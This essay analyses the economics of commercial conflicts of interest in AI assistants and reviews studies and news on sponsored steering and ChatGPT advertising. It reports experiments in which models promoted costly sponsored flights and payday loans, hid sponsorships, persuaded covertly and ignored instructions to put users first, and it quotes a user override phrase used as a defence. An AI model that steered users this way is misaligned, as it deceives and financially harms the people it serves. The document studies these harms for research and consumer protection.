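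A user who notices the steering may stay anyway, because switching is inconvenient or the other assistants seem no better, and this lowers the provider's expected loss. A regulator or journalist could raise the expected loss, because if either discovers the steering, the provider might be fined and lose many customers at once.

A customer's value to the provider includes the side revenue it expects from her in future. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser loses the licence to advise after an unsuitable sale, so the prospect of larger future commissions makes the adviser less willing to give bad advice for a commission today. But in that model everyone learns whether the product was suitable, whereas the traveller has a good flight and may never hear of the $200 alternative.

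Steering through the questions an assistant asks is even harder to see. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studied it with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant might ask about legroom because the sponsored airline offers plenty of it, but never ask how much price matters to the user. The user answers truthfully, and the assistant ranks the flights correctly based on her answers. An auditor who checked only the ranking would find nothing wrong. The simulation shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often real users lose out because of it.

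Users' expectations also matter. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010), companies raise their prices and the commissions they pay a broker when customers are naive about his conflict of interest, and the customers pay no direct fee for his advice. Similarly, a user who thinks that a free assistant costs her nothing may be paying for it through a higher price for her flight.

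With visible ads, the corresponding risk is that users get annoyed and leave. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of the same form for this case, under which a provider should show an ad only when the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer. By this reasoning, hidden steering is more tempting to a provider than visible ads, because it drives users away only if they find out.

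### How economists describe the incentives of AI agents

Shahidi and colleagues, discussing how firms will price AI agents (software that acts on people's behalf), observe that human agents often charge a percentage of the transaction. These commissions can be high when two agents work against each other, because the best agents are scarce and strong incentives make them work exceptionally hard. Neither reason applies to software, which is cheap to copy and gets no satisfaction from money. A commission wouldn't make an AI assistant search harder for a flight, and it affects the recommendation only because the provider receives it and controls the assistant.

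*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2008) describes a firm that needs its salespeople both to find customers and to advise them. Rewarding sales tempts them to sell unsuitable products, so the firm has to weigh its losses from such sales against the cost of motivating its staff. The provider of an AI assistant avoids this complication because it can change the system prompt instead. It can't blame an overeager salesperson for the result, although the assistant may still behave in ways the provider didn't intend.

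The pricing schemes that Shahidi and colleagues list correspond to different kinds of side revenue. A fee per token rewards the provider for long answers if the fee exceeds the cost of producing a token, whereas a flat subscription rewards it for short ones. They also list a subscription combined with a fee per prompt or per token, which resembles Ellis and McGuire's mixed payment. In the model, the same scheme can be harmless at one provider and harmful at another, depending on λ.

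Rothschild's comment on their chapter, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, puts more emphasis on who controls the assistant. He argues that a chatbot on a company's own website serves the company, not the consumer it appears to represent, and he expects people to move to assistants they control themselves. That would remove much of the side revenue from sellers. But unless the user builds her own assistant, some company still supplies it and can still profit from an unnecessary upgrade or from her data.

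Rothschild also considers whether advertising must work against users. In his pessimistic scenario, businesses pay for preferred access unrelated to what the consumer wants. In his optimistic one, they spend the money on better products and on proving their quality. The estate agent model allows for both, since a commission causes no conflict when the option that earns it is also best for the user.

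He also objects to comparing assistants with an ideal adviser instead of with what people would manage alone. If the traveller would have found only a $450 flight by herself, the $380 recommendation saves her $70, so she is right to use the assistant. She still bears an agency cost of $180, because an unbiased assistant would have saved her $250.

The model's main simplification is that it takes prices as given. Hadfield and Koh mention work by Shota Ichihashi and Alex Smolin in which an assistant biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's prices. This bias could leave consumers better off overall, even if some recommendations looked poor at current prices. Hadfield and Koh leave open how market incentives will shape the design and pricing of AI agents, and a model of one provider and one user can't answer that question.

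### Testing the model

To test the model, a researcher would need the provider's side revenue from each answer, its cost of supplying the answer and how much the user loses compared with the best alternative. The researcher would also need either λ or the chance that users notice, how many then leave and how much those users were worth to the provider. Outsiders can estimate the user's loss by comparing recommendations with the available options, but most of the other data is in the provider's records.

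Economists have estimated comparable weights for human advisers. *Competition and Incentives in Mortgage Markets* (Robles-Garcia, 2020) used records of every mortgage issued in the United Kingdom in 2015 and 2016. Brokers received an average of £720 per sale from the lender and £140 from the household. When a lender paid a broker £100 more, its share of that broker's sales was 2 percent higher, even though brokers had repeat business and a reputation to protect.

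That correlation alone isn't enough to estimate the broker's stake, because lenders might pay more to brokers whose clients already suit them. Robles-Garcia therefore modelled each choice of mortgage as maximising a weighted average of the household's and the broker's interests. She inferred what households wanted partly from borrowers who went directly to a lender, assuming that borrowers who used brokers had the same preferences about mortgage terms. She used differences in local business taxes to check for hidden ties between brokers and lenders. On average, the household and the broker split the gains almost equally. This doesn't mean that λ was 1, since the model doesn't measure both parties' interests in pounds.

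A similar study of AI assistants would need commissions that varied between sellers or over time, a record of what the assistant recommended, and evidence of what similar users chose without it. The model predicts that, at a given commission, steering will be more common when the sponsored option is only slightly worse for the user. If an assistant favoured sponsors equally often however much users lost, the provider would not be weighing those losses the way the model assumes.

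Ellis and McGuire suggest another way to calculate λ, by comparing how strongly the provider and the user respond to money. In the conversation example with λ at 0.5, an extra 1 per minute in advertising revenue lengthens the provider's preferred conversation by one minute. A charge of 1 per minute would shorten the user's preferred conversation by half a minute. Dividing the user's response by the provider's gives 0.5, which is λ. The calculation is exact only if each minute costs the same to supply and the user knows what a minute is worth to her. The second condition is doubtful for someone who relies on the assistant's advice.

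A provider's decisions can also put limits on λ. If a provider knowingly accepts a $38 commission when doing so costs the user $180, its λ must be below 0.21. If it refuses, its λ may be higher, or it may have a rule against commissions. Experiments in which researchers write the assistant's instructions can measure how much users lose and how often they notice, but they can't measure λ because the researchers have no customers to lose.

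## Will an assistant steer users when told to, and do users notice?

Unlike an estate agent, who can simply recommend a quick sale, the provider of an AI assistant has to get a model to give the biased advice. Steering is also profitable only if few users notice and leave. Researchers have tested both points by writing the assistant's instructions themselves. In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson reported in *Of Models and Tin Men* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task.

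### Recommending the sponsored flight

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models. In each trial, the system prompt described the model as the assistant for a booking site that had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. It suggested favouring those airlines but didn't require it. A user then asked for help with a trip, and the model had a choice of two flights with similar schedules. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, which reused the prompts word for word, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and style of answer (immediate, or after written reasoning).

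In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. A revision in August changed some of the figures. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. The wide range between models matters for the conflict of interest because a booking company can replace a model that rarely recommends sponsored flights with one that does so more often.

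The users' messages hinted at their wealth through their jobs and circumstances. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of wealthier users and 48.6 percent of poorer ones. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended it to poorer users more than half the time, though Grok 4.1 Fast did so 80 percent of the time. Written reasoning widened the gap, lowering the rate by about 9 percentage points for poorer users and raising it by about 17 for wealthier ones.

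Sponsorship may not explain all of this gap. *Et Tu, Brute?* tested assistants that could read a user's emails and had no sponsor. For the same request, they recommended flights that cost $85 more than the baseline to wealthy users and $51 less than the baseline to poor ones. In Wu and colleagues' test, the sponsored flight was also the expensive one, so a model that matched price to a user's wealth would appear to favour the sponsor when the user was rich. That would not explain the high rates among poorer users.

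Wu and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gives to the user and to the company, in a variation of the test that stated the user's wealth and the commission rate. Their equation is

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. β measures how much the model responds to the user's extra cost as a share of her wealth, and γ how much it responds to the commission. Most models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth. Their response to the commission was weaker and less consistent.

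*Just Ask for a Table* repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the user's money affected the model's recommendations much more than the size of the commission did. For a user with $5,000, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 71 percent of trials whether the commission was 1 percent or 20 percent. With the commission at 10 percent, the rate rose from 10 percent for a user with $500 to 88 percent for a user with $200,000.

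So the model responds to a suggestion about whom to favour and adjusts for what the user can afford, without calculating what the provider would earn. This is enough for the provider, which can do that calculation itself when it decides which airlines to name in the system prompt. But the weights Wu and colleagues estimated therefore describe the model's behaviour and are little guide to λ, the provider's stake.

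The adjustment for wealth was also unreliable. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the expensive one in 21 percent of trials on average. When the user could afford neither, the average was 32 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the expensive ticket to poorer users 93 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that models recommend it less often in the first case because users are unlikely to buy a flight they can't afford, which would mean that this behavior protects the booking company as much as the user.

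### Silence about sponsors, and payday loans

In a second test, the user asked the assistant to book a specific flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so about 94 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast every time. Grok 4.1 Fast also described the alternative more favourably than the user's choice in about 95 percent of those replies. Since Wu and colleagues had assigned the sponsorships at random and the sponsored flights cost more, a neutral assistant should have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time.

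Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in the models' replies. But when a model mentioned the sponsored flight, it did not disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average, and it left out the price 21 percent of the time. Mostly older or weaker models left out prices, but some of the most careful models did not disclose the sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus never left out the price and hardly ever praised the sponsored flight over the user's choice, yet it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Such omissions bias advice, as when an estate agent doesn't tell a client what he expects the next offer to be.

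Wu and colleagues next tested whether models promote services that the user doesn't need. A student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote study services such as Chegg when necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but some also mentioned a sponsored service. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47 percent of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

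An unneeded advertisement after a full answer does the student little harm, but the last test had much higher stakes. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt again told the model to promote a service when necessary for the user's benefit, this time payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1 percent of replies, while every other model in this test did so in at least 60 percent. Those models included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which had never recommended a study service, so how rarely a model promotes one kind of product is a poor predictor of how often it will promote another.

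### How far to trust the percentages

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53 percent. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to wealthier users, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

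The replication also shows how much these percentages depend on which model judges the replies. In both studies, another model reads each reply and decides whether it recommends the sponsored flight. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the measured rate was 47 percent with GPT-4o as the judge, 65 percent with gpt-oss-120b, and 71 percent with GPT-4o mini. The share of replies judged to hide the sponsorship varied even more, from 5 percent to 34 percent. In one early run, the judge could also read the models' private reasoning. It counted the word "sponsor" there as disclosure to the user, which lowered the measured rate of concealment to 3 percent. Comparisons between models or conditions that use the same judge are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

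The models promoted payday loans even more often than in the original study. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions using keywords instead of a judge, so a reply that warned against the loans could count as promoting them. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the rate of such errors below 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to support that figure. Even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the true error rate could be near 10 percent, though it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

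A hint in the system prompt does not always have an effect. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tested one on GPT-6 Sol, which had to ask a simulated shopper a question before a separate model recommended one of two products. When the instructions mentioned that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but asked the model to stay helpful, GPT-6 Sol nearly always asked about both products' strengths, and none of the 40 recommendations changed. When the instructions were to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40 to 70 percent. The shopper was worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none. GPT-6 Sol is newer than any model Wu and colleagues tested, but the task is also different, so it is unclear which difference explains why the model did not respond to the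 hint.

### What a user or a provider can do with a sentence

The replication's most useful finding concerns what the user can add to her request. The researchers tried four short additions in the flight test.

| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended: ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
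| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Telling the assistant to be independent worked worst, possibly because some models treated the instruction as role-play and kept following the system prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* attributes most of the effect to the table, arguing that price dominates once all the flights are side by side. But the request for a table also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well. The experiment did not test a request for a table alone. Leaving the assistant no discretion seems to work, which is easy when the user cares only about price but harder when she wants advice on what to care about.

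The test also favoured the user because the model was given both flights. On a real booking site, the provider could leave out the $500 flight, and the assistant would then produce an accurate table of expensive ones. The user also has to think of asking. The researchers propose teaching people to ask, but they accept that this would not help someone in financial distress who gets a recommendation for a payday loan.

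Providers can write protective instructions too. Wu and colleagues told models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models shifted in the instructed direction, but many did not fully comply. In the replication, an instruction to serve only the customer lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 percent, whereas the user's request for a table lowered it to zero. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight more often after any of the three instructions, and often did so more than 90 percent of the time even when told to consider only the user. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it less often after all three.

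In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom a shopping assistant works for and found that the assigned role itself creates a bias towards sponsored products. This fits with earlier evidence from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), in which assistants that shopped for a buyer and had no sponsor consistently penalised products with a sponsored tag. The same kind of model can therefore favour or avoid sponsored products, depending on whom it works for.

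Even when an assistant works for the buyer, a shop can steer it by influencing what it sees. *CAVEAT* (2026) built a shopping site that put the shop's preferred products in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the search results and favoured them in the default ranking. An assistant could re-sort or filter the results, but it might rely on the shop's ranking instead of checking each product against the user's request.

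### Do people notice?

*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which 179 participants used a chatbot that could work personalised advertisements into its answers. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred answers that contained hidden ones. The quality of the answers was little help in detecting them, because serving advertisements lowered the models' scores by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks. AIhub's article on the experiment, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), adds that people who treat a chatbot as a companion or therapist easily forget that a company runs it for profit.

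In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both what people chose and what they noticed. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one book, which they would receive afterwards, from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored, without telling the participants. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored title about 20 percent of the time.

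Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher. The others used one of four versions of a chatbot. One listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade participants to choose the sponsored titles. The third added a "Sponsored" label and an upfront warning that the chatbot would promote some titles. The fourth had instructions to persuade participants without letting them notice.

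| How the participant shopped | Chose a sponsored title | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored titles first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
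| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the titles a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias receive a score of zero.

Switching from search to chat made little difference on its own, and the 4.4-point increase could easily be due to chance. Persuasion did change people's choices, and its effect was similar for all five models in the experiment, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had been so reluctant to recommend expensive flights. The instruction to persuade was more direct here, and the sponsored book was no worse for the reader than any other, so a model had less reason not to comply.

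The share of participants choosing a sponsored title was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still help somewhat, since a true reduction of up to about 12 points is consistent with the standard errors. Even that reduction would leave the share at about 49 percent, far above the 26.8 percent for a chatbot that only placed sponsored titles first. The experiment tested labels only alongside active persuasion, so it didn't measure how well they work on a promoted title with a neutral description.

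The detection score reached only 35.1 percent even though the chatbot had labelled the sponsored titles. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected a sponsored label with bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, the score understates how many people saw the labels. This could also explain why the labels had so little effect, since a reader can know that a publisher paid for a title to appear and still take the chatbot's praise for it as sincere.

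Without labels, only 22.3 percent of participants reported any bias under active persuasion, and 14.6 percent under concealed persuasion. Those who did were usually right about which titles the chatbot had promoted (80 and 68 percent, respectively). Concealment also made the persuasion less effective, reducing the share of sponsored choices from 61.2 to 40.7 percent.

Whether steering pays depends on how likely users are to notice it, which these figures roughly estimate. In the earlier flight example, the commission is $38 and a user is worth $300 in future profit. If persuasion worked as well on travellers as it did on readers, the share choosing the sponsored flight would be 34.4 percentage points higher than if the assistant simply showed it first. That would earn the provider about $13 more per user. If the 22.3 percent who noticed bias all left, the provider would lose about $67 per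 user, so persuasion would pay only if fewer than one in five of those who noticed left. Even a low detection rate can therefore make steering unprofitable when customers are valuable. But real users probably notice less, since nobody asks them after a conversation whether the assistant seemed biased, and the experiment did not test whether anyone would stop using the chatbot.

### Did the steering hurt anyone?

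After participants chose a book, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of it. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which titles had been sponsored and repeated the offer. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. The drop was just as large among participants who had seen labels and a warning from the start.

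Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because people valued the books they had been talked into as much as other participants valued theirs. A simpler explanation is that sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were as good as the rest on average, and a reader who switched to one may have lost nothing. Comparing a book with a dollar is also a blunt measure of its value, since most people in every group preferred the dollar. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but not that the redirected choices were worse.

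Wu and colleagues' flight test, by contrast, involves a clear loss of $500 or more per ticket, but no person decided whether to buy. Together, the two results don't show that 61 percent of travellers would pay double for a flight if a chatbot recommended it, because a price difference that large is much easier to spot than a change of novel.

*The Illusion of Choice* comes closer to measuring harm to people, because its decisions had known right answers. Participants used an assistant that looked up evidence before advising them. When the researchers planted misleading sources and told the assistant to slant the evidence, participants' accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. The accuracy of AI agents deciding on people's behalf fell by up to 28 points. The planted sources make it hard to say how much damage a provider could do through instructions alone.

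### Disloyalty or obedience?

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blogger at View from the Wing objects that the flight test shows only that models follow instructions. The blogger considers this good for AI safety, and not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steers its users. The blogger also objects that the researchers equate the best flight with the cheapest.

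The point about real products is correct, and it also applies to the experiments with people. The researchers told the models to promote something, so the results measure how readily models comply and how strongly users respond, not whether any provider gives such instructions. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of earlier experiments on advertising to AI agents, which tested only advertisements that researchers designed.

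If the assistant is only the provider's instrument, the models were obedient and any disloyalty is the provider's. Similarly, Wu and colleagues would hold the websites that deploy chatbots responsible, as well as the companies that develop the models, because most models can also follow instructions to favour the user. Developers train models for this kind of obedience. *Just Ask for a Table* points to a proposal that models should prioritise instructions in the system prompt over the user's, and argues that a sponsor's hint works because of this priority.

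But some of the models' promotion went beyond their instructions. The instructions on study services and payday loans asked for promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit. A student whose maths problem is already solved doesn't need Chegg, and it is hard to see how a payday loan could be necessary for someone already in financial trouble. GPT-5.1 went further against its instructions when it recommended the sponsored flight to users it had been told to put first. A booking company that wanted to treat its customers fairly would have reason to complain about that model. This is a flaw in the model rather than a conflict of interest, unless the company knows about it and chooses not to fix it.

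Models can also favour their maker without being asked to. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, coding assistants had to choose which company's AI to use in the software they were writing. With a free choice, Claude picked the tools of its maker, Anthropic, more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex picked OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude mostly did not. The preference could be an accident of training, if each model had seen more examples of its own maker's tools. Either way, it brings the maker business, so the maker has little reason to remove it.

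*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) distinguishes "platform agents", which act for the company that controls them, from "agent advocates", which serve the user and have no competing obligation to a platform. By this standard, following a sponsor's instruction is routine for a platform agent but would betray the user of an agent advocate. The paper predicts that the first successful assistants will be platform agents by default.

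The distinction protects users only if they know which kind of assistant they are dealing with. A shop assistant who recommends the shop's own brand doesn't deceive customers, because they know who pays him. But a traveller might ask a booking site's assistant for a flight as she would ask a friend who knows about airlines, and in the tests the typical model brought up a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsor.

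## What do assistants in use today promote?

Providers decide what real assistants promote, whereas in the experiments researchers chose this and instructed the assistant accordingly. So far, the large providers that sell advertising say they keep ads in labelled units, separate from the assistant's own advice. ChatGPT is the best-documented case.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, once wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers. Google now earns most of its revenue from ads (Reuters Institute, *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*). OpenAI reversed its position on advertising more quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that he hated ads and regarded them as a last resort (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). He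 had also warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy (The Decoder, *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*).

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads after all. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT tells users. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans have no ads.

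By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). They had spread to Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries by then. The largest single expansion covered 31 countries, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*. In October the total reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

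OpenAI has also changed how it chooses ads. In February, it said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, now lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the system as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a simple second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid.

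In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay per click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase. If they paid only for views, OpenAI would earn the same from an ad however good the answer above it was. When they pay per click, an answer that completely settles the user's question may cost OpenAI money, because the user has less reason to click. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has made answers worse for this reason, but the incentive to do so is stronger now than when the pilot began.

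### Health, money and the changing rules

At first OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", but it has since loosened that rule, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In July it set out which health and financial advertisers it might accept, and in August it allowed ads for legal services in the United States. American users can now see ads from approved advertisers for health insurance, hospitals, dietary supplements, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. OpenAI still refuses ads for debt settlement and credit repair.

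OpenAI's ad rule now depends less on the subject of a conversation and more on the person's situation. OpenAI bars ads from conversations in which someone reveals a sensitive health condition, grief, or serious financial hardship. A spokesperson told Marketing Brew that general questions about exercise or diet may carry ads (*ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*). The user in Wu and colleagues' payday-loan test should therefore see no ad, because he has told the assistant he is in trouble. A user who asks about personal loans without explaining why might see one. The protection depends on what people disclose and on how well OpenAI's software interprets it.

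OpenAI had said in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so the change did not break a promise. But Search Engine Journal noticed in August that OpenAI had updated the February announcement three times without correcting the passage on regulated topics. A user who looked up the rules there would have believed that OpenAI kept ads away from health topics.

### What outsiders have counted

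SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts from the United States on 23 July 2026. Deda reports that 25.94 percent of the answers came with an ad. Every ad was a single offer below the answer, as OpenAI had promised.

A few companies placed a large share of the ads. BestMoney, a comparison site, placed at least 13.56 percent of all ads, and Booking.com placed 62.57 percent of those on travel prompts. About one ad in seven was no more relevant to the user's question than an ad picked at random. For example, a prompt about a newspaper subscription produced an ad for a Texas electricity company. Such an ad is a nuisance, but it is unlikely to make the user choose a worse newspaper.

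ChatGPT differed most from AI Mode, Google's conversational search, on health. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69 percent of healthcare prompts and AI Mode on 2.64 percent, although their overall rates were similar. OpenAI has thus gone much further than Google in showing ads in a field where bad advice can harm users. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules, since all the prompts were commercial and OpenAI permits some health advertising.

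In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied who sees the ads. They ran a sock puppet audit, in which 91 simulated accounts represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is about one ad for every 35 conversations, a far lower rate than SE Ranking found, perhaps because SE Ranking used only commercial prompts.

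Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. The odds of receiving an ad (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 0.98 times as high for every extra $1,000 of median household income. This compounds, so if the pattern holds over a wide range of incomes, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer has about 0.36 times the odds. Because 0.98 is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47.

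Lurie and colleagues found no significant effect of race but caution that their sample was too small to settle the question. They could not determine why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The audit also doesn't show that poorer users were worse off, because it counted ads, not purchases. In the laboratory flight tests, models steered wealthier users more often, but those tests measured the assistant's own recommendations, which OpenAI says its ads do not affect.

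### Other providers, and one that refuses ads

Qiu and Mei compared what the main providers officially said about advertising as of May 2026. The table gives their findings for the services other than ChatGPT.

| Service | Paid promotion | How the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Ads above, below and, in some markets, inside the AI-written summary |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Ads below the answer, with a message explaining their connection to the conversation |
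| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Helps users find products; conversations may affect the ads they see in Meta's other apps |
| Perplexity | None in product listings | Users can buy through the assistant, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, no advertiser influence on answers and no unrequested product placements |

Google's use of ads differs between its products. By July, SE Ranking found ads on 29.45 percent of commercial prompts in AI Mode, often two side by side. But Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), and Qiu and Mei found no official record of any by May.

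Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that Microsoft put ads in Copilot before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT. Copilot differs in introducing each ad with a message, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice". Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose the ad, and the message explains why the ad is relevant to the user. The ad is separate from the answer, but the tailored explanation makes it more like advice. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels did little to reduce the effect of a chatbot's active persuasion, but nobody has shown that a short introduction to an ad has a comparable effect.

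Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it said that it wanted Claude to act unambiguously in users' interests, so it would keep Claude free of ads. It advertised the decision during the Super Bowl with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic left itself room to change the policy. MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free, Mocks ChatGPT Ads* (2026) quotes it as saying that if it needs to revisit the policy, "we'll be transparent about our reasons for doing so". In late November it was still ruling out ads, but Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that its stock-market listing and heavy financial commitments could test that position.

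The pledge to keep Claude ad-free also leaves room for other conflicts of interest. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad-free*, Anthropic is exploring having Claude make bookings and purchases for users, and could earn money from them. A commission on a booking would create the same conflict as the $560 flight to Chicago, without any advertisement. Even a flat fee, the same for every seller, would give Anthropic a reason to prefer that users buy something rather than nothing.

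### When the provider also works for the seller

Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the current ads a "basic starting point" in September. That month OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These let a user who clicks on an ad chat with an assistant that represents the advertiser. The furniture retailer Wayfair is among the companies trying them. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI labels these assistants and keeps them separate from the user's original chat. Advertisers can also let AI rewrite an ordinary ad's text to suit the conversation it appears in.

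By November, businesses could publish such an assistant for free. Users then reach it through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations instead of an ad. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, told Digiday that the assistant should be the same whether users reach it through an ad or a recommendation (*OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*). OpenAI builds it from the seller's instructions and product list, and doesn't let sellers use their own assistants.

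OpenAI therefore supplies both the assistant that advises the buyer and the one that represents the seller. The estate agents Levitt and Syverson studied were in a similar position when a buyer had no agent, and they seemed unwilling to risk the double commission by bargaining hard for a client. OpenAI has less at stake in any one sale, because the user buys on the seller's own site. The labels should also tell her when she has moved from one assistant to the other. But if ChatGPT came to favour businesses that had set up these assistants, she would find it hard to tell, because the recommendation that sent her there would look like any other.

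Amazon combines the roles more completely, because it runs both the shop and the shopper's assistant. It can earn money from its own products, other sellers' fees and the advertising those sellers buy. Its Buy for Me feature can also order from other companies' websites, but the shopper's search still starts in Amazon's app, where Amazon decides which products come first. Customers who know this can give the advice less weight, but that may be harder once the assistant also places the order and they never look at the alternatives.

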